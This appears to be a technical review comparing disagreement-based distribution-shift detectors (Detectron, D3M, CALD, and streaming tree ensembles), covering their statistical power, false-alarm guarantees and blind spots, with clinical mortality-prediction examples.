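| 20 | 45 ± 10 | 93 ± 5 | 25 ± 28 |
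| 50 | 74 ± 12 | 99 ± 2 | 69 ± 33 |
| 100 | 91 ± 11 | 100 ± 0 | 93 ± 10 |
| 200 | 99 ± 1 | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 1 |

D3M needed about 100 cases to nearly match what the Detectron's entropy version achieved with 50. That is a modest increase for a method that needs no training data after deployment. With small batches, the spread in power between monitors is a bigger problem, because an operator would normally use one monitor, not the average of ten. On heart disease with 50 patients, seven monitors with a power of 90% and three with 20% would produce roughly the reported average and spread. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M's results on small batches are noisier and weaker than those of other methods.

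The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues puts D3M slightly ahead of the Detectron in three of nine settings: ten heart disease patients, ten CIFAR-10.1 images and 50 Camelyon17 images. But the two methods were tested at different significance levels. Nguyen and colleagues state a level of 10% for all their experiments, yet their 63 figures for the Detectron and the six other methods are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. Even the H-divergence figures match, although Nguyen and colleagues describe a version without autoencoders. They therefore appear to have copied the older results without adjusting for the different level.

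Raising the significance level increases a test's power even if nothing else changes. With ten heart disease patients, the Detectron's disagreement version had 24% power at the 5% level, compared with 38% for D3M. If the test statistic were roughly normal with the same spread before and after the shift, raising the level to 10% would increase the Detectron's power to about 37%. For ten CIFAR-10.1 images, the same calculation increases its power from 37% to 51%, above D3M's 40%. The correction could be smaller, because Nguyen and colleagues counted only monitors with a measured false-alarm rate below 10%, and some of those rates may have been much lower.

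The 2025 comparison also leaves out the Detectron's entropy version, which had a power of 45% with ten heart disease patients at the stricter significance level. If the comparison had included it, D3M would not have led with those ten patients or with 50 Camelyon17 images. D3M would have kept only its small lead on ten CIFAR-10.1 images, before any correction for the significance level.

The tuning described earlier also favoured D3M. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly for their power against harmful shifts, so the results may be better than an operator would get on an unfamiliar shift. They did use new random seeds for the final runs, so the averages aren't just from the luckiest trials in the search.

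The monitored classifiers also differed. Ginsberg and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes through the data, while Nguyen and colleagues trained a different network for ten. A fair comparison would give both methods the same classifier f, or at least classifiers with the same loss of accuracy, and set both thresholds at the same level.

### The age-mixture experiment

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on the age shift in the hospital records, using batches of 200 patients. They trained f on patients aged 18 to 52, 0.8% of whom died within 14 days. They then replaced between 0% and 100% of each test batch, in steps of 20 percentage points, with patients aged 85 or older, whose death rate was 7.8%. D3M and the other tests all flagged the harmful shifts, and D3M's power was competitive at every proportion.

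This experiment is closer to the hospital's task than sorting photographs, but it is too easy to show which test is better. Even at the 20% mixture, 40 of the 200 patients are over 30 years older than anyone in the training data. Age is one of the roughly 900 features in the records, so a rule that raises an alarm at the first patient over 52 would detect every mixture with no false alarms. A batch of 200 is also well above the sizes at which the Detectron had its advantage. The result does show that D3M can work on a large set of real clinical records, although the paper reports the significance level as 5% in the results caption and 10% in the text.

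### Later comparisons

The closest thing to an independent replication is a heart disease experiment by Marchant and colleagues in Melbourne, which used the Detectron's public code. If the results for shifted and unshifted batches followed normal curves with equal spread, the areas under the ROC curve they found with the original loss would correspond to a power of about 37%, 61% and 98% at the 5% level for 10, 20 and 50 patients. Ginsberg and colleagues reported somewhat lower power for the disagreement version, at 24%, 57% and 82%.

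The agreement is encouraging, although Marchant and colleagues used five classes instead of two. Their results support the Detectron's power on small batches, but they did not run any two-sample tests, so the results don't show that it outperforms them. Saragih and colleagues built on the Detectron because they consider it the strongest method for fewer than 100 cases, but their endorsement adds no new measurement.

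In the CALD paper of 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other methods, again at the 5% level but with batches of 128. CALD's results depend on which prior-fitted network it monitors, so the table gives both:

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| H-divergence | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Black box shift detection (softmax outputs) | 89% | 94% | 81% |
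| Highest class probability | 96% | 97% | 74% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 100% | 19% | 71% |
| CALD with TabICL | 99% | 100% | 71% |

At this sample size, two ordinary tests detect the heart disease shift every time, while CALD misses it in 29% of trials. On CIFAR-10.1, CALD is the best of these methods, but comparing only the network's highest class probability on old and new images does almost as well. The larger batches are probably only part of the reason the ordinary tests improved on the 2022 results. In the CALD experiments, a pretrained network first processed the images, which gave every test informative features to compare.

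The comparison leaves out the Detectron and D3M, so it does not compare the disagreement tests directly. It is also not independent, because two of CALD's developers worked on D3M. Its results fit the earlier evidence that the disagreement tests' advantage in power is largest with tens of cases and can disappear at around 100.

All three shifts in these power tables lower f's accuracy, so every alarm counts as a success. A test that flagged every difference between P and Q, harmful or not, would have 100% power on all three. So high power on these datasets is no evidence that a test would not flag a harmless shift.

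## Does more disagreement mean that the model has got worse?

A hospital that receives an alarm wants to know whether f now makes more mistakes. The test instead measures how easily other classifiers can contradict f on the new patients. Papers on disagreement tests use the word "harmful" for both, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Harm by error and harm by disagreement

In the D3M paper, Nguyen and colleagues give two definitions. The first is the ordinary one: a shift is harmful if f has a higher error rate on Q than on P. The second replaces the unknown labels with a rival classifier h. If f has an error rate of ε_f on P, a shift is harmful in this second sense when the function class contains an h that meets two conditions:

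- h's error rate on P is at most ε_f.
- h contradicts f more often on Q than on P.

Ginsberg and colleagues define harmful covariate shift similarly, but without singling out f. A shift is harmful if several models that all perform well on P disagree with one another more on Q than on P. They argue that models with the same generalization set should behave alike on every distribution in that set. If the models don't behave alike on Q, then Q lies outside the set, and the operator can no longer assume that f works there. This conclusion is weaker than saying that f has become less accurate.

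Neither definition of disagreement uses the correct labels on Q. An operator can therefore look for this kind of harm in an unlabelled batch, but may also find it when f has not lost any accuracy.

### Thresholds and intervals

In a small example, each input is a single number, P is uniform between 0 and 1, and Q is uniform between 1 and 2. The classifier f predicts class 1 for inputs above 0.5 and class 0 otherwise, and it is always right on P.

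Suppose first that the function class contains only threshold rules, which predict class 1 above some cutoff. Any such rule that matches f's perfect accuracy on P must have its cutoff at 0.5. It then predicts class 1 for every input from Q, as f does, so it never disagrees with f on the new data.

Now suppose the class also contains intervals, which predict class 1 between two endpoints and class 0 elsewhere. The interval from 0.5 to 1 is also perfect on P, but it predicts class 0 for every input from Q, so it disagrees with f on the entire batch.

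Whether f is right on Q depends on the true labels above 1, which P does not reveal:

| Function class | True class above 1 | f's accuracy on Q | Harmful by disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 100% | No |
| Thresholds | 0 | 0% | No |
| Intervals | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| Intervals | 0 | 0% | Yes |

The second row can occur only if the true rule is not a threshold. The theory behind D3M rules out this case by assuming that the true rule belongs to the function class and does not change. Under those assumptions, any shift that makes f less accurate is also harmful by disagreement, because the true rule can serve as h. It makes no errors on P and disagrees with f exactly where f is wrong.

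Those assumptions still allow the third row, where f is right about every new case but the shift counts as harmful. Two hospitals could use the same f on the same patients and get opposite verdicts, because one had chosen f from a class of thresholds and the other from a class of intervals.

### How far disagreement can rise

Nguyen and colleagues measure harm by disagreement with a quantity called ξ. For each rival that is at least as accurate as f on P, take the rate at which it contradicts f on Q and subtract the rate at which it does so on P. The largest of these differences is ξ. They prove that

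ξ = TV − 2η.

TV is the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 1 in the example because the two distributions do not overlap. The definition of η uses an artificial data set. Half of its inputs come from P and have f's predictions as labels, and the other half come from Q and have the opposite of those predictions as labels. η is the lowest error rate that any good rival achieves on this data set minus the lowest that any classifier could achieve.

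With thresholds, the only good classifier is f itself. It is right on the half from P and wrong on the half from Q, so its error rate is 50%. An unrestricted classifier would make no errors, so η is 0.5 and ξ is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. With intervals, the rule that ends at 1 gets both halves right, so η is 0 and ξ is 1.

To do well on the mixture, a rival must agree with f on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. ξ therefore measures how well good rivals can tell old inputs from new ones, regardless of f's accuracy on Q. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, η can be low for a very flexible function class, so most shifts then have a positive ξ.

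When the hospital replaces its bedside monitors, the serial numbers in its data change. If the function class is flexible enough, it contains a rule that agrees with f on the old serial numbers and reverses f's prediction on the new ones. This rule is as accurate as f on P and contradicts f on every new patient, so ξ is 1. Yet f ignores the serial number and is exactly as accurate as before. This does not show that the Detectron would learn such a rule in a few passes through the data.

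The operator can rule it out by deleting the serial number from the records. Ginsberg and colleagues mention more general ways to make a model insensitive to a harmless change. A convolutional network, for instance, can recognise an object wherever it appears in the image. Rivals with the same built-in tolerance cannot use such changes to disagree with f. This works only for changes that somebody anticipated.

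In their theory, Nguyen and colleagues analyse an ideal version of D3M. It finds the highest rate at which any good rival contradicts f on P, called ε_p, and the highest rate on Q, called ε_q, rather than computing ξ directly. The two maxima may come from different rivals. The test then looks for evidence that ε_q is larger than ε_p.

A small change to the example gives these quantities less extreme values. Suppose the true boundary on P is at 0.55, so f is wrong on 5% of P. A threshold anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6 is now at least as accurate as f. The one at 0.6 contradicts f on 10% of P and on none of Q, so ε_p is 10% and ε_q is 0. With intervals, ε_p is still 10%, but ε_q is 100%. The increase of 90 points is slightly less than ξ, which is still 1, because the interval from 0.5 to 1 contradicts f on none of P and all of Q. In general,

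ξ ≥ ε_q − ε_p ≥ ξ − 2ε_f.

So the ideal test checks for a somewhat stricter condition than harm by disagreement, and the difference shrinks as f becomes more accurate on P.

### From disagreement back to error

Nguyen and colleagues try to connect the two kinds of harm with a lemma. They assume that the labelling rule has not changed and that the total variation distance between P and Q is at most κ. According to the lemma, harm by disagreement and harm by error are equivalent if a rival contradicts f more often on Q than on P by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is f's error rate on P.

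No real shift can satisfy this condition. The total variation distance κ is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set, including the set of inputs on which h contradicts f. The difference in disagreement is therefore at most κ, but the lemma requires it to be at least 2κ. In the first interval example, κ is 1 and ε is 0, so the disagreement rate would have to rise by 200 percentage points. One step of the lemma's proof also uses the fact that the difference is at most κ.

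A more careful version of the argument lowers the requirement to a difference above κ + 2ε, which still cannot be met. f and its rival are interchangeable, so better algebra cannot solve the problem. In the interval example, both are perfect on P, and the unlabelled batch is the same whichever of them is right on Q. Any condition that refers only to P, Q, f and its rivals therefore gives the same result in both cases, although f's accuracy on Q is 100% in one and 0% in the other.

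The proof does establish the other direction, that a worse model means more disagreement, because the true rule can serve as the rival. An alarm is still evidence that the training data do not settle whether some of f's answers on the new data are right. To conclude that f has got worse, an operator also needs some reason to believe that the rivals are often right. The CIFAR-10.1 experiment provided such a reason for that data set, since the Detectron's early disagreements were disproportionately on images that f had misclassified.

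### What D3M's false-alarm guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues describe D3M as provably resistant to alarms about shifts that do not make f worse. For the ideal version of the test, they state that if a shift is not harmful, then

false-alarm rate ≤ α + (1 − α) · O(exp(−nε₀² + d)).

Here α is the significance level, n is the number of training cases, d is the VC dimension of the function class, and ε₀ is a safety margin in the accuracy that the rivals must reach on the training data. The second term approaches zero as the training set grows.

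The theorem assumes that the shift is "not harmful", which here means that no good rival contradicts f more often on Q than on P. In the interval example where f is right about everything, one rival contradicts it on every new case, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the ideal test would raise an alarm on practically every batch. An operator therefore can't rely on the theorem to limit alarms just because f's accuracy is intact.

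The guarantee has a second problem, which affects even the shifts it is meant to cover. Suppose each record can contain up to 100 warning flags. Among the old patients, the flags always occur together, in 10% of records. Among the new patients, each flag still occurs in 10% of records, but independently of the others. The model f is wrong for half of the patients who have the first flag and right for everyone else, so its error rate is 5% before and after the shift. The function class contains f, the true rule and 100 other functions, one for each flag, each of which reverses f's prediction when its flag is present.

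Each of these rivals has a 5% error rate on P, the same as f, and disagrees with f on 10% of patients in both distributions. The true rule disagrees with f on 5% in both. The shift is therefore harmless by either definition. But the test uses the highest disagreement rate among the rivals on the batch, which tends to rise after the shift. In an unshifted batch of 50, all 100 rivals disagree with f on the same patients, and the 95th percentile of the number of those patients is 9. In a shifted batch, the rivals' counts are independent, and the highest of the 100 exceeds 9 in 92% of batches. More training data would not lower that 92%.

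The proof wrongly treats an upper limit on the chance variation in unshifted batches as the actual threshold, which can be much lower. Equal disagreement rates for each rival are not enough to control false alarms when the shift gives the search more distinct rivals to choose from.

These results concern the ideal test. In practice, D3M responds to f's confidence, which is a better explanation than its theory for why it would ignore some benign shifts. For example, new serial numbers would not change f's probabilities, so they would not change D3M's result.

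### Half-yearly hospital data

The D3M paper's evidence on benign shift comes from the internal medicine records. Nguyen and colleagues trained f on older admissions and applied the monitor to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The number of patients fell from 18,233 in the first half of 2018 to 7,396 in the second half of 2021. The share who died within 14 days ranged from 3.0% to 4.5% and was highest in the first half of 2020. The model f lost little or no performance in any period, and D3M raised few alarms, while the rival methods raised more.

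A hospital would hope for this kind of result, and it came from real records over a period that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The alarms from the rival monitors suggest that the inputs had changed, so there was a shift for D3M to detect when it raised no alarm. The same kind of monitor, with the same settings, detected the harmful age shift.

But the experiment favours D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues reported only D3M monitors that raised few alarms on fresh unshifted data and describe no similar selection for the rival methods. A monitor selected this way will probably also raise few alarms on data that have changed only slightly. The result also comes from one hospital network and one gradual change, and does not show how D3M responds to a large change in the inputs that leaves accuracy intact.

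### Fourteen shifts, half of them benign

The CALD paper reports a much broader test, for which Nguyen and colleagues collected 14 data sets. Seven were ordinary tables, and seven were images or text that pretrained networks had turned into tables of features. They ran CALD on two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN and TabICL, and compared it with 15 other methods, but not with the Detectron or D3M. Each result is an average over ten repetitions, each with 50 shifted batches.

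They called a shift harmful if it lowered TabPFN's accuracy by more than

√(ln(1/δ) / N),

where N is the number of cases used to measure accuracy and δ is the accepted probability that chance alone produces such a drop. With N = 1,280 and δ = 5%, the limit is 4.8 percentage points. Seven shifts exceeded it and seven did not.

This criterion counts a shift as harmful only if the drop in accuracy is distinguishable from noise, but a smaller drop can still matter. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model had to recognise blond hair. Its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.8% after the shift, so its error rate nearly doubled, but the shift counts as benign. With 5,000 cases instead of 1,280, the limit would be 2.4 points, and four of the seven benign shifts would count as harmful with the same drops. An operator might therefore want some of the "false" alarms below.

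The benign shifts are varied. In Adult Income, which uses US census records from 1994, the old cases are men and the new ones are women. In the diabetes data, the old cases are emergency hospital admissions and the new ones are planned admissions. The new Amazon reviews come from different reviewers, the new credit-card customers have been to graduate school, and the new Folktables records come from a different US state. The bank data contain telemarketing calls from before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. In CelebA, the old portraits show blond men and non-blond women, while the new ones show non-blond men and blond women.

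The table shows the share of benign batches on which each method raised an alarm. The last row shows the average alarm rate on the seven harmful shifts, where higher is better.

| Shift | Accuracy before and after | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Black box shift detection | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 82.0%, 91.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes | 88.6%, 90.9% | 92% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
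| Amazon | 64.5%, 63.0% | 8% | 13% | 25% | 34% |
| Credit default | 84.7%, 81.9% | 100% | 24% | 24% | 100% |
| Folktables | 79.9%, 76.8% | 2% | 58% | 29% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | 90.2%, 85.9% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA | 95.2%, 90.8% | 73% | 3% | 36% | 46% |
| Average, benign | | 53% | 43% | 53% | 83% |
| Average, harmful | | 77% | 95% | 88% | 94% |

Maximum mean discrepancy flags nearly everything, as the theory of two-sample tests predicts. CALD is clearly more selective, but it still flags about half of the benign batches. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge these failures and say that no other method matches CALD's balance between harmful and benign shift.

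That is a fair description of CALD with TabICL, at least on these averages. With TabPFN, black box shift detection had the same rate of false alarms as CALD and detected more of the harmful shifts, without any retraining. A test that uses only the network's highest class probability also did well, detecting 95% of harmful batches, the same as CALD with TabICL, and flagging 55% of benign ones.

Much of CALD's advantage over that simple test comes from one data set, Adult Income. Without it, the average false-alarm rate is 50% for CALD with TabICL and 48% for the highest class probability.

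### Why CALD stayed silent

CALD raised no alarm on Adult Income with either network, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because the anchor loss changed a lot. It separated the women's records from the men's perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1. CALD raises an alarm only when the anchor loss falls, and here it rose after the shift.

This could be a sensible response. The women's incomes were easier to predict, so contradicting those predictions may have interfered more with fitting the anchor set. But the loss also rose on Folktables with TabPFN and on CelebA with TabICL, where accuracy fell, and it dropped on the diabetes data, where accuracy improved. The direction of the signal therefore doesn't reliably show whether performance got better or worse.

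In all four of these cases, the test's lack of response also depends on how Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate. For each data set and network, they tried 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 and kept the largest rate that gave a stable signal. They counted a signal as stable if the average anchor loss of shifted batches stayed on one side of the average for unshifted batches late in training. When neither of the two larger rates was stable, they used 0.0001. This happened in exactly four of the 28 combinations of data set and network: Adult Income with both networks, Folktables with TabPFN, and CelebA with TabICL. An operator can't repeat this procedure, because it uses batches already known to have shifted.

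CALD also flagged fewer than half of the benign batches in three other combinations. Two of them used the Amazon reviews, where the areas under the ROC curve were 0.55 and 0.60, so there was hardly any change to detect. The third, credit default with TabICL, is the only case in which CALD had a stable learning rate and left most of the batches unflagged despite a visible benign shift, though the area there was only 0.70.

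With one learning rate fixed in advance, CALD's average detection performance was similar to its performance with tuning, but the average can hide large differences between data sets. Tuned CALD with TabPFN detected CIFAR-10.1 in nearly every batch, but with the rate fixed at 0.001, the average anchor loss hardly changed between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. An operator also can't tell from the average whether CALD would still raise no alarm without tuning in the four cases where tuned CALD raised none.

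### Does a stronger signal mean more harm?

Within a single kind of shift, CALD's signal does grow as the model's accuracy falls. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. As they gradually raised the share of birds with the unusual background, accuracy fell and CALD's area under the ROC curve rose steadily from 0.5 to 1.

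They also constructed artificial data with two features, where they could vary harm and novelty separately. Rotating the boundary between the classes made the model less accurate, and CALD's signal rose with the rotation. Moving the inputs along the boundary did no harm. CALD hardly reacted to a move of 0.7 standard deviations, but it raised alarms at 2.1 and 7.1.

Across different kinds of shift, more disagreement does not reliably mean a larger loss of accuracy. With TabPFN, CALD flagged 92% of batches from the diabetes data, where accuracy rose by 2.3 points, and 19% of batches from Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points. A hospital that ranked these alarms by frequency would investigate the diabetes data first, even though only the Camelyon17 shift reduced accuracy.

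Nguyen and colleagues explain this by noting that accuracy changes only if probability moves towards or away from the inputs that f gets wrong, while the anchor loss depends on the features of all the new cases, including the many that f gets right. A shift that rearranges only the cases f gets right leaves accuracy the same but can still change the interference between the two gradients. They conclude that a monitor that relies on features in this way cannot track harm perfectly.

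They propose adding a second signal, which estimates the loss of accuracy from f's confidence:

μ = (average probability of the correct label on old cases) − (average highest class probability on new cases).

If the first average is 88% and the second is 80%, the estimated loss is 8 points. The combined test raises an alarm only if the anchor loss is unusually low and μ is above a chosen limit. Requiring both conditions can only remove alarms, so it cannot make false alarms more frequent, but it may also remove a correct one.

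The estimate is good only if the network's confidence remains accurate on the new cases. Nguyen and colleagues note that modern networks are often overconfident even on familiar data, and that nobody can check this assumption about the new data without labels. The second signal is therefore useful when f's confidence falls along with its accuracy, but not when f is confidently wrong, in which case the combined test could be worse than CALD alone.

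### When an alarm withholds a service

A false alarm can also affect the people whose data triggered it. Ginsberg and colleagues give an example in which the Detectron raises an alarm on CelebA faces with darker skin. They worry that operators may respond to such alarms by withholding a service from those people.

If f is less accurate for these people, the alarm has exposed a serious fault, and continuing to use f could harm them. If f is just as accurate as before, switching it off denies them a working service because they were rare in the training data. The disagreement rate can be the same in both cases. An operator can tell which case applies by getting correct labels for a sample of the new faces, which is quick for a visible attribute such as hair colour. For 14-day mortality, the hospital has to decide whether to keep using f for the affected patients while it waits for the outcomes.

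## Which harmful shifts does the test miss?

After an alarm, the hospital knows to check f. If a harmful shift raises no alarm, staff keep acting on unreliable predictions until the outcomes reveal the problem. Sometimes the test misses a shift because a small batch looks ordinary by chance, and larger batches make this rarer. But it can also miss a shift because of what it measures or how its classifiers learn, and then testing more patients may not help.

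### A new rule for the same inputs

Suppose f predicts death for a group of patients whose risk of dying is 60%, so it is correct for 60% of them. The hospital then introduces a treatment that halves their risk. f still predicts death, but only 30% of them now die, so its accuracy in this group falls from 60% to 30%. Their records look the same as before, so a new batch has the same distribution as the calibration batches. A test at the 5% level therefore raises an alarm about 5% of the time, however large the batch.

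In the CALD paper, Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the lost accuracy, which shows what information is missing:

lost accuracy = average over old cases of [Q(x, y)/P(x, y) − 1] · e(x, y).

Here e(x, y) is 1 if f is wrong about the case and 0 otherwise. The ratio compares how often input x occurs with correct label y after the shift with how often it did before. It is the product of Q(x)/P(x) and Q(y | x)/P(y | x), and an unlabelled batch gives information only about the first. In the treatment example, Q(x)/P(x) is always 1, but survival becomes 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as common. Before the shift, f was wrong about the 40% who survived, so accuracy falls by 0.4 × 0.75, or 30 points.

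Nguyen and colleagues also tested CALD on artificial concept shifts, in which they kept the inputs unchanged and permuted the correct labels, for example by exchanging the two classes. On nine of ten data sets, the area under the ROC curve stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. The area had to stay nearly the same because CALD never uses the correct labels of the new batch. The result confirms that no information about these labels leaked into the test.

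For comparison, they changed the proportions of the classes while keeping the distribution of inputs within each class the same. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for five of the ten data sets:

| Data set | No shift | New class proportions | Permuted labels | Accuracy lost with permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98 points |
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
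| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |
| Bank marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| Heart disease | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 52 points |

CALD clearly detected the new class proportions on seven of the ten data sets, although they hardly affected accuracy, but it missed the disastrous change, which was permuting the labels. It did respond to the permuted labels on Covertype, where the task is to identify types of forest, but only because the researchers sampled those batches by class, so permuting the labels also slightly changed which inputs they drew. On the heart disease data, even unshifted batches looked shifted, so the results for the two shifts there mean little.

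CALD missed the new proportions on the bank marketing and diabetes data because the classes have similar inputs. With two classes, the total variation distance between P and Q is

(change in one class's share) × (total variation distance between the two classes' inputs).

If one class's share rises by 40 points and the distance between the classes is 0.25, the inputs move by only 0.1.

An ordinary two-sample test cannot detect a pure concept shift either. The hospital needs labels for that. It can compare f's predictions with outcomes as they arrive, taking particular care after a known change such as a new treatment. If the treatment also attracts different patients, a disagreement test may raise an alarm, but it would do the same if the treatment had no effect.

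### A function class that is too simple

A test can also miss harm when the inputs change a great deal, if every available rival makes the same mistake as f. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where the true boundary between two classes is a quadratic curve. One group of new points is close to the training data and another is farther away. Linear classifiers that fit the training data agree on both groups. Quadratic classifiers can disagree about the distant group only, while polynomials of degree three or higher can disagree about both.

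If f is linear, the Detectron therefore has no rival it can use to detect either shift. Ginsberg and colleagues call this limitation unavoidable, but argue that a model too simple for its task will often perform poorly even on familiar data, so nobody is likely to deploy it. They also consider the problem less serious for large neural networks and for models built with expert knowledge.

The reply works only if the old data show that the model is too simple. Suppose patients are at high risk if their temperature is above 39 °C or below 35 °C, but f can use only a single cutoff. Nobody in the training or validation data is below 36 °C, so a cutoff at 39 °C classifies all of these patients correctly. During a cold winter, the hospital admits patients with hypothermia, at around 33 °C. The model f wrongly classifies them all as low-risk, and the disagreement rate is zero because every other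 single cutoff that fits the old data does the same.

A two-sample test would easily detect this shift, because the old and new temperatures do not overlap. Even a classifier limited to one cutoff, at 35 °C, could separate the two groups, because it doesn't also have to predict the old patients' risk correctly. The operator could instead allow each rival classifier in the disagreement test two cutoffs, but that departs from the Detectron's definition and would make alarms about harmless shifts more likely.

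### A poorly trained model

Even when the function class contains the true rule, a poor f can weaken the test. In the ideal version of D3M, a rival must be at least as accurate as f on P. The less accurate f is, the more rivals qualify, and some of them often disagree with f even on data from P. The calibration threshold is then high, so a shift can't raise the disagreement rate as far above it.

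In the D3M paper, Nguyen and colleagues describe this failure as a second regime of harmful shift. In this regime, some good rival contradicts f more often on Q than on P, but the highest rate among all good rivals is no higher on Q (ε_q) than on P (ε_p). They state that the test's power is then only of the order of the significance level α, no matter how many cases the operator collects. A higher α would increase both the power and the rate of false alarms.

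In one example, inputs from P are uniform between 0 and 1, the true boundary is at 0.5, and the classifiers are single cutoffs. The trained classifier f has its cutoff at 0.7, so it is wrong on the 20% of old inputs between 0.5 and 0.7. Every cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 is at least as accurate on old inputs, and the one at 0.3 disagrees with f the most, on 40% of them. After the shift, 35% of inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and the rest lie above 0.7. The error rate of f rises from 20% to 35%, but the largest disagreement between f and any of these cutoffs falls from 40% to 35%.

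With batches of 50, the 95th percentile of the calibration results is 26 contradictions. An unshifted batch exceeds this 3.1% of the time, and a shifted one only 0.5%. With batches of 500, the test would almost never flag a shifted batch.

If f had a cutoff of 0.52 instead, its error rate would be 2% before the shift. If the new inputs between 0.5 and 0.7 are evenly spread, it would be 3.5% afterwards. The test would still miss the change, but there would be far less harm to miss. The definitions give a general limit for two classes:

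- ε_p is at most 2ε_f, where ε_f is f's error rate on P. A rival can contradict f only where one of them is wrong, and each is wrong on at most ε_f of old inputs.
- ε_q is at least f's error rate on Q, because the true rule is itself a good rival.

So a shift that more than doubles f's error rate cannot fall into the second regime, as long as the true rule belongs to the function class and has not changed. The ideal test may miss a rise from 20% to as much as 40%, but if f starts with a 2% error rate, the limit is 4%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend training f to generalise well on familiar data before monitoring it.

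The theorem is too pessimistic in some cases because its proof compares upper limits on the alarm rates before and after the shift, not the rates themselves. In the earlier example with 100 warning flags, the highest disagreement rate was 10% on both P and Q, yet the test raised an alarm on 92% of shifted batches. If that shift had also made f slightly less accurate, it would have belonged to the second regime, and the test would still have detected it.

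In the cutoff example, half of the old inputs lie below 0.5 and none of the new ones do, so an ordinary two-sample test would detect the shift. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against a large old sample would detect it in every batch of ten new inputs.

### Too much training

If training continues long enough for g to memorise every batch, the calibration threshold rises to 100% and the Detectron can no longer raise an alarm. With a small batch, the threshold reaches 100% well before the average disagreement rate does. Suppose g contradicts f on each unshifted patient with a probability of 75%, independently of the others. With ten patients, it contradicts f on all of them in 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of calibration runs, so the 95th percentile is ten and no batch can exceed it. If the probability is 50%, the 95th percentile is eight, so nine contradictions are enough to raise an alarm. With 50 patients,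 the test loses its ability to raise an alarm only when the probability reaches about 94%.

This supports Ginsberg and colleagues' rule of thumb that training should stop when the disagreement rate on unshifted data is about 0.5. The operator can check for overtraining before deployment, since calibration results close to 100% are a clear sign of it.

Ginsberg and colleagues also write that an operator can tune the training on either the new batch or unshifted data, as long as both then get the same training. Only unshifted data are safe for tuning, because choosing a stopping point by its result on the new batch breaks the false-alarm guarantee. Repeating the calibration with the chosen stopping point does not restore the guarantee.

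CALD is also sensitive to the amount of training. With TabPFN, it detected only 19% of batches from Camelyon17. Too high a learning rate explains this failure better than a decoder too small to separate subtle shifts, which is what Nguyen and colleagues suspect. When they fixed the learning rate at 0.001, below the rate they had selected, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.675 to 0.999 with the same decoder.

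A lower learning rate is not always better. At 0.001, CALD with TabPFN detected only 37% of batches from PACS, a collection of pictures in several artistic styles, even though accuracy on PACS fell by 28 points. It detected all of them in the main experiments, which used a tuned learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but the difference is large.

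A two-sample test can catch what the disagreement test misses on some shifts but not others. Maximum mean discrepancy detected every shifted batch of 128 samples from Camelyon17 and PACS. On CIFAR-10.1, none of the four two-sample tests in the 2022 comparison detected more than 12% of batches of 50, so an operator with an overtrained Detectron would have had little else to rely on.

### Trees that only grow

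Some learners have the opposite problem and barely respond to the training that should make them disagree. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that learn continuously from a stream of data. Their incremental decision trees start small and grow as data arrive. A tree splits a leaf only when one split is clearly better than the next best on the data it has seen, and it stores no old data, so it cannot rebuild itself from them.

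They adapted the disagreement test to ensembles of 100 such trees:

1. Divide each incoming batch into an earlier and a later part.
2. Make two copies of the ensemble. Train one on the earlier part and the other on the later part, with the ensemble's own predictions reversed as labels.
3. Within each copy, measure how often each pair of trees disagrees.
4. Compare the two sets of disagreement rates with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and report a change if they differ significantly.

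They ran the same procedure with ensembles of 100 small neural networks on artificial streams of 90,000 cases. Each stream had five changes, which were abrupt in some streams and gradual in others. For abrupt changes, an alarm within 7,500 cases of the change counted as a detection, and any other alarm counted as a false alarm.

On the ten streams with abrupt changes and reported results, the trees were slower than the networks on nine. The trees' average delay was about 1,960 cases, compared with 910 for the networks, and they raised 85 false alarms in total, compared with 14. The table shows three of these streams, with the average delay in cases followed by the number of false alarms in brackets. It also includes the detectors BNDM, which uses only the inputs, and HDDM_A, which tracks the model's errors and so needs labels.

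| Stream | Disagreement, trees | Disagreement, networks | BNDM | HDDM_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA0 | 2,025 (0) | 365 (1) | 173 (0) | 71 (0) |
| RBF2 | 2,840 (12) | 910 (4) | 89 (48) | 1,781 (8) |
| Hyp1 | 2,000 (18) | 490 (0) | 1,893 (40) | 61 (2) |

Sá Neves and colleagues blame the rigidity of the trees. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a leaf contains 900 patients who survived and 100 who died, so it predicts survival. The test then adds 50 new patients to the leaf with the label "death". The share of survivors falls only from 90% to 86%, so the leaf still predicts survival for all 50. The tree can predict death for some of them only if the evidence is strong enough to create a new split.

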